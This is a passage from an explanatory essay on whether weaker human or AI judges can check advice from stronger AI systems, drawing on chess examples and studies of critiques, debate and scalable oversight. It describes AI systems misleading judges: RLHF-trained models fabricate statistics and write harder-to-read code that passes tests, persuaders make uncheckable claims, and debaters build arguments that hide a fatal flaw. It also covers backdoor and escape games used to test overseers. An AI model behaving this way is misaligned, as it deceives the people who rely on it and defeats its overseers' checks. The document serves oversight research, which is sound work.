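The formula also describes finding the line, whereas someone who reads the engine's output already has the moves but still has to work out why the alternatives are worse. The formula doesn't measure how hard that is, and it was too hard for the player rated 1450 in Willis's exercise.

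### Doing better with a machine without beating it

A player can gain from advice that he can't follow. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of 84 recent chess studies, separate two kinds of gain. Let *P(H)* be the person's score alone, *P(A)* the machine's score alone and *P(H+A)* their score together:

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

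The tournament players in Lebanon illustrate the difference between augmentation and synergy, although their adviser was human. With the strong adviser's answers, the higher-rated half of the players scored 50.8%. This was 9.6 percentage points higher than they scored without advice (the augmentation), but 24.2 points lower than the 75% the adviser scored alone (a synergy of −24.2).

This pattern is apparently common with machines too. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people did better on average with AI help than without it, but that people and AI together did not do better on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Only seven of the 84 chess studies measured synergy, and none of them involved only language models.

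A person who overrules a much stronger machine has far more chances to do harm than to help. Suppose a player and a chess engine disagree in 100 positions, and the engine is right in 95 of them and the player in the other five. If the player overrules the engine 20 times, that corrects at most five mistakes and introduces at least 15. The best policy is to accept every move without judging it. This is safe with a chess engine because nobody doubts that it is strong and playing to win.

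The person may still be useful for selecting and tuning the AI system. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues of chess tournaments, in which ordinary chess ability predicted results less well once players could use strong engines. Skill at selecting and tuning the engines mattered more.

People can also learn from a stronger machine and then play without it. In a 2025 study also described in the review, Schut and colleagues extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess. They chose teachable ideas that were missing from human games and showed examples to four elite grandmasters, who then performed better. The study measured learning rather than how well the grandmasters judged advice, and four of the world's best players are a poor guide to what a club player could learn.

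### Plausible mistakes about chess

Chess engines supply moves and numbers but no reasons, while the reasons that language models can give in fluent English are often wrong. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. The move does centralise the queen, but it doesn't attack the bishop, and a pawn blocks the file.

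Researchers broke chess comments into small statements and had a language model check them with an engine and other chess tools. By this test, 22.0% of GPT-5.4's statements were false when it had no tools, compared with 9.2% when it could use the same tools.

To see whether the automatic checker was reliable, Hebbar and colleagues asked four players with Lichess blitz ratings between 1800 and 2200 to check 50 claims. The players saw one claim at a time and marked it correct, mostly correct, incorrect or impossible to determine, rather than choosing between rival claims. They could also see engine analysis, so they probably did better than they would have unaided.

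Any two of the players agreed on between 73% and 91% of the claims, with "mostly correct" counted as a rejection. This sounds high, but the researchers had deliberately chosen mostly claims that the automatic checker had rejected. Suppose two people each reject 80% of the claims at random. They will both reject a claim 64% of the time and both accept it 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68% without looking at the board. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

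kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two people agreed on 77% of the claims, kappa would be (0.77 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.28. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the four players together, kappa was 0.285. Hebbar and colleagues warn that kappa can be misleadingly low when most claims fall into one category, and advise reading it alongside the raw percentages.

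The four strong club players, who had an engine beside them, agreed mainly on clear errors. All four rejected 29 of the 50 claims with high confidence. The pair who agreed least often did so on 73% of all the claims, so they must have agreed on only about a third of the other 21.

The study also had no independent list of right answers, so the players' agreement with the automatic checker doesn't measure accuracy. Each player agreed with 83% to 94% of the checker's rejections but only 14% to 57% of its acceptances. Hebbar and colleagues think their checker misses many errors. The players may also have been stricter, since they could reject a claim for being only mostly correct. The study can't show how the ability to check such claims changes with playing strength, because it had only four players, all with similar ratings.

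A comment can also be accurate but leave out the main point. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools, mentioned only 60.9% of the ideas that human experts picked out in the same positions. Readers who don't already know the missing idea can't tell from the comment that it was left out.

The models' criticism of moves was also unreliable unless they had an engine. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 of 265 moves bad, close to the true number of 41, but only about a fifth of the moves it criticised were bad. With tools, it identified the bad moves almost perfectly. Whether the model used an engine may therefore be a better sign of whether to believe its criticism than how the criticism is worded.

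### Research ideas before and after the experiments

A player can check a claim about a queen's path by looking at the board, but nobody can check whether a research idea will work until someone tries it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of ideas before and after other researchers carried them out.

The ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 of them, and human experts wrote the other 19. The researchers assigned each idea at random to one of 43 participants, who spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers rated ideas and projects individually from 1 to 10, rather than choosing between a machine's idea and a person's, and did not know where each idea came from.

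| Average rating | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Before the experiments, the model's ideas scored higher than the human ones on every measure. Afterwards they scored lower on every measure, but with only 43 ideas, those final differences could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger that the model's scores fell further than the human ones, a difference that was significant on all four measures. Someone who had funded the model's ideas because of their higher initial ratings would, judging by the later ratings, have gained nothing.

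The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Before the experiments, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of a model's idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards, almost all considered the results, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that they had overlooked in the proposals.

Some of the fall in scores might have come from changes that participants made to save time and money. In six of the model's ideas, participants replaced ratings by human judges with automatic ratings. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

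The reviewers were experts who could understand the proposals, so lack of skill doesn't obviously explain their mistakes. They had no experimental results to go on, but this was equally true for the human ideas, whose average ratings for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed after the experiments. The model's proposals apparently had features that impressed reviewers without making the research better. The correlation between an idea's ratings before and after the experiments was weak in most cases, so the stable averages for human ideas don't show that reviewers could tell the good ones from the bad.

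### Answers trained to win approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the training can reinforce whatever made those answers convincing.

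Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people were worse at judging a model's answers after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used two kinds of task and small models that are now old.

In the reading task, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering saw a long passage, a question and two possible answers, along with the model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to choose the right answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to accept or reject a single program, and could run it on their own test cases. The judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

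| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks. In the first reading experiment, after the model was trained, judges who read its argument were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. The programming figures look better, but those judges were accepting or rejecting a single program and could run it, so the difference doesn't show that people judge programs better than stories.

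In the reading task, the trained models made up statistics and quotations that judges found more convincing than those invented before training. Their wrong arguments were also more consistent. In the programming task, the training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on such tests. After training, some incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, which left judges more dependent on testing.

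The judges' detection rate fell from about 70% on the untrained model's programs to 52% on the trained model's, even though they spent slightly longer on the latter (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. If half of all programs are correct and a judge never rejects a correct one, the formula for finding no flaw gives 77% confidence that a program he accepts from the untrained model is correct, and 68% for one from the trained model.

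### What the training experiment leaves open

A later critique disputes why the models became misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the reward models in the reading task had not received the passage. They could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

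During training, the models received only a short opening section of each passage, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can earn a higher reward only by arguing better for whichever answer it gives. When Chandna and colleagues repeated this training, their models learned to answer almost every question with the same letter, A or B.

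They then repeated one of the reading experiments with the full passages and a newer model, which they also let reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so having the full passages made a large difference.

Wen replied that the team had left the passages out deliberately, because human judges in earlier research had not had the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that Wen's paper didn't mention the choice. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges, the other reading experiment or the programming experiment, although they found that the programming setup had also truncated about a third of the problems.

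The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it doesn't challenge the finding that people accepted many more wrong answers from these particular models. The flaw it describes also matters for advice, because a reward model without the story is in much the same position as a judge who can't check an answer. An adviser can win approval from either by being persuasive, whether or not it is right. When the reward model had the full story, being right became a better way to win approval.

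### Persuasion when the judge cannot check

A judge who can't check an answer may rely on how convincing the argument for it is. That works only if good arguments are usually more convincing than bad ones, and it fails if the adviser is persuasive for reasons other than the quality of the argument.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current AI systems are in typed conversations. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked about it with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. They did not choose between two advisers, or accept or reject an answer. The proposals had no agreed right answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake.

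The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They moved people's ratings by an average of 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further. Even after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, the debaters were still less persuasive than the AI.

The AI was also better at changing behaviour. In another experiment, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

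The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. This is a correlation between groups, so it doesn't prove that adding a false claim would persuade a given reader.

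People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, which allows about 23 seconds for each of 37 claims, including the time to read the messages and reply. People probably couldn't have checked most of the claims in that time, even though each might have been easy to check on its own. This resembles the earlier finding that longer explanations from language models made people more confident but no more accurate.

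Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's average persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading doesn't help someone who has to accept or reject a plan at the end of the conversation. The follow-up didn't measure whether people had discovered any errors, so the delay may have weakened the influence of true claims as much as false ones.

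The AI's advantage over the human persuaders was slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

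## Which aids help a weaker judge?

The judges in the previous section mostly worked without help, and they missed many mistakes they might have recognised if shown where to look. Researchers have tried to make the judge's task easier, often by having a second AI system look for faults in the first one's answer. In many of these experiments the judge is also an AI system, weaker than the one it judges, so it isn't clear how far those results apply to people.

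### Pointing out the flaw

A reviewer may never find a bug in a large program on her own, but if somebody tells her which line is wrong and which input makes it fail, she can check by running that input. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, uses this example in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) to illustrate the principle that evaluating work is easier than generating it. He thinks the principle holds in many fields, including sport and smartphones, but grants some exceptions. For instance, signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's signature.

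The bug example shows something narrower than the principle. The reviewer may be bad at evaluating the whole program, but she can answer the smaller question the critic has given her. Leike sorts tasks by how much help people need to evaluate them. People can evaluate the easiest tasks alone, and harder ones with an assistant whose work they can check. If the only way to demonstrate a bug is a complicated test that might contain mistakes, the reviewer needs another assistant to check the test. Leike concedes that it is hard to know how much help a given task needs, and therefore when to trust the assistant.

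In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested a language model's critiques as an aid to human judges. The judges saw a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, such as a story's setting, and listed all the faults they could find in the summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The same model had written some of the summaries. People had written the others, some with a deliberately hidden flaw.

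The hidden flaws give the clearest result, because the writers had recorded what they were. Judges found them 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, with a standard error of 5 points on each figure. Even with critiques, then, they missed more than half. If half of all summaries are sound and a judge never objects to a sound one, the formula for finding no flaw implies that he should be 58% confident in a summary that passes his check when he works alone, and 65% confident when he has critiques.

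Judges also accepted some bad critiques. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the objections valid when judges had help and 73% when they didn't. Because judges raised more objections with help, valid ones rose from about 0.6 to 1.0 per summary and invalid ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

These judges were not clearly weaker than the model. They could do the task themselves in about ten minutes, and the model had learned to write critiques from examples by the same pool of people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that critiques help people who overlook things, but weaker evidence that they help people who couldn't do the task at all.

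### What the critic leaves out

A critic can help in this way only with flaws it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues compared the flaws models could notice with those they could describe. They had a model write two summaries, then selected the better one by two methods. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each summary was to be flawed. The second used the model's written critiques, with people judging how serious each criticism was. The first method selected better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models.

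One explanation is that the models had detected faults that they didn't report. Another is that some summaries resembled the work of writers who often made mistakes, so a model could predict that a summary was flawed without identifying the flaw. Among problems with definite answers, the probability estimates did better on logic problems, but the critiques did better on addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

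Steyvers and colleagues found a similar gap between language models' internal confidence and their explanations. A judge might therefore benefit from asking for the critic's probability estimate as well as its objections, though he can't check a probability the way he can check a bug.

### One line through the tree

A critique may be wrong, and so may a reply to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed letting the argument continue until the judge can settle it. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information, and that system wins and the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

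They illustrate the idea with the board game Go, but it works the same way in chess. Suppose an adviser recommends a bishop retreat. Black has three possible replies, and White has two possible answers to each.

| Black's reply | Result of White's first answer | Result of White's second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a pawn | White wins the pawn back | White loses a rook |
| Moves a knight to the centre | White loses a knight | Material stays equal |
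| Gives check with the queen | White loses a rook | White loses a knight |

The retreat is bad because White has no good answer to the check. A player working alone might look at the first two replies, find a good answer to each and accept the move. In a debate, the critic names the check, the adviser picks the answer that loses least, and the judge sees that White is a knight down. The judge doesn't have to think of the check or look at the other five results. If White had a good answer to the check, the adviser would give it, and the critic would have no better reply to try.

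Debate saves the judge more work as the tree grows. If an adviser names only the first move of the mate in three described earlier, 810,000 lines remain to be examined, but the judge of a debate would follow only one. That line is good evidence only if both sides choose well. If the critic overlooks the check and names the knight move instead, the adviser will win the debate with a bad move.

In theory, debate greatly extends what a judge can settle. To check a supplied answer, the judge asks whether there is an *x* that passes a test. A debate answers a longer question:

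∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's quick check at the end. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The adviser chooses x₁ and x₃, and the critic chooses x₂, so the adviser needs a first statement it can defend against every objection. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect play and enough turns, an efficient judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more.

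One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose an adviser claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. The judge can't count them all. But the adviser has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and a critic points to a half where the count is wrong. The adviser then has to split that half in the same way. After at most 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

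In the only experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. The systems could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent them, whereas someone debating in words can make up facts.

### Debates before weak judges

Later experiments had mixed results, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues reported that one or two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate did help when the judge couldn't see the passage. That same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains or none when the judges were weak language models that could see everything relevant.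 A debater who quotes a hidden passage gives the judge new evidence, so a gain in that setting doesn't show that debate helps a judge evaluate an answer he can already see.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether it does, using only language models as judges. The judge saw a problem and a stronger model's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The test used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out the rule behind some coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

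In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own answer unopposed. In the debates, a critic also read the answer, said whether it agreed and gave its reasons. The critic was free to agree, so neither side had to defend a position it would have rejected.

| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score with debate |
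|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises a judge for giving the same verdict every time. For each verdict, let *a* be the share of the judge's uses of it that were right, and *b* the share of answers deserving it that received it. The F1 for that verdict is 2ab/(a + b), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1s for "correct" and "incorrect", scaled to 100. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time but gets a macro-F1 of only 41.

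Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, though the gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions. Judges in these pairings accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. The critic could supply an input on which the program failed, or show that the proposed rule didn't fit one of the grids, and the judge could check either claim.

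The small changes in the other two pairings could easily be due to chance. In both, the critic was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the answer, so it could add little. These judges also worked through the problem themselves less often in debate. In a sample of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the share in which gpt-oss-20B had done this fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and the share for Qwen3-4B fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that gained from debate had worked through the problem in at least 88% of the reviewed verdicts in both conditions.

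Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. This is a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairings. The two conditions also failed together, so the experiment can't show whether meeting only one would have helped a judge.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers left out the later speeches, the three judges that had benefited gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. On these tasks, a single independent critique worked about as well as a full debate. But the models weren't trying to deceive the judge. Later exchanges might matter more against a liar with a ready answer to the first objection.

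### When the overseen system gets stronger

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how an overseer's success falls as its opponent becomes stronger relative to it. Their players were all language models too. In each of four games, an overseer model tried to stop or see through an opponent told to defeat it. The researchers measured each model's general strength by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbots' answers. They then fitted lines relating each side's success in a game to that rating.

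| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general strength | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | Both sides improved, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | Both sides improved, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
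| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in an imaginary scenario | Overseers improved, opponents hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do far better than the other games at least partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other games. At larger gaps, the estimates fall further in the other games and settle near 50% in debate.

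The estimates allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if two steps each have a 40% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 16%. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game.

The strongest model in the experiment had a rating of 1377 and the weakest 1103, a gap of 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap depend on extending the fitted lines. The attackers' faster improvement in Backdoor Code should also be interpreted with caution, because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

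### When both sides appeal to the same principles

After the second deception chess game, one reader argued that debate is not a good safety technique, because a judge much weaker than the advisers can follow only general principles. One adviser can tell a beginner to bring out his pieces, and another can tell him to attack while the enemy king is exposed. Both rules are sensible, and which one applies depends on the details of the position. Conor, the honest adviser in that game, had this difficulty with Max.

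Elasky and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of this objection. Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points from debate, though it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while gpt-oss-20B gained almost nothing on programming problems, 59% of which it could solve. A judge who can't solve a problem may still be able to confirm a specific fault in someone else's solution.

Programs and grid puzzles often have such faults, but advice about a quiet bishop retreat may not have any. Even if a critic had told the player rated 1450 that Black could take his pawn, he couldn't have seen why that was winning for Black. The debaters would have had to continue until White lost a piece or the game, perhaps dozens of moves later. The liar could then have blamed a later mistake instead of the pawn advance.

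People may also check less than the successful models did, as when Max took the rook despite Conor's warning.

### A flaw that nobody can find

A liar can make a debate fail even when the judge understands every step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions in which people acted as debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano had already changed the rules to make it harder for liars to dodge questions or change their meaning later, but a liar could still often build a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither side could locate.

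They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. The honest debater can show with a standard test that it isn't prime, but she can't find its factors. The liar picks some number X and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but she can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. In the debate about counting primes, by contrast, the critic knew which half was wrong and so could refute the adviser.

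The honest debater can only tell the judge that the liar's argument has a mistake somewhere, and the liar can say the same about her proof. If the liar's argument has 1,000 steps and only one is false, a judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The rest of the time, he sees 20 correct steps, just as he would in an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble in a real debate, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than her test. They were more worried by the physics debates, because as far as they could tell, a liar could do the same thing for every question they had studied. The liar supports a false answer with a claim that might be true and that an honest person might make, then supports that claim in the same way. After many steps, even the liar may not know which claim is wrong.

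They don't report how often such arguments fooled the judges. They concluded that a judge can rely on debate only when the argument is short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. An expert may rightly trust a conclusion because of years of experience, yet have no argument of either kind to give a layperson.

### Leaving the steps to a program

A program that checks every step of an argument can protect a judge from mistakes that nobody can locate. In a formal proof, the adviser writes both the theorem and its proof in a language with exact rules, such as Lean. The program accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by those rules. The judge doesn't have to trust the adviser or understand the argument, but he still has to check that the adviser has proved the right statement.

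This can be harder than it sounds. Suppose he asks for a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a conjecture that resisted mathematicians for centuries. The adviser returns a formal proof that for every even number *n* above 2, there are primes *p* and *q* such that

n − p − q = 0

This claim is weaker than the original, though it looks the same, because Lean's natural numbers can't be negative and it treats 2 − 5 as 0. Any two primes that add up to at least *n* therefore satisfy the equation. For *n* = 4, the adviser could use 5 and 5, although their sum is 10. The program would correctly accept the proof, but the proven statement would be trivial. The judge could discover this without reading the proof, but only if he knew how Lean subtracts or thought to test such an example.

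A formal proof helps only when somebody can state the question in exact terms. A surgeon can't prove in Lean that an operation will help a patient, because no set of axioms describes the patient.

Even in mathematics, AI systems don't always supply formal proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, and only some had been formally checked. When a manuscript has been checked, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. Mathematicians have to read the others in the ordinary way, and they can miss a mistake for a long time, as they did with Kempe's proof about coloured maps.
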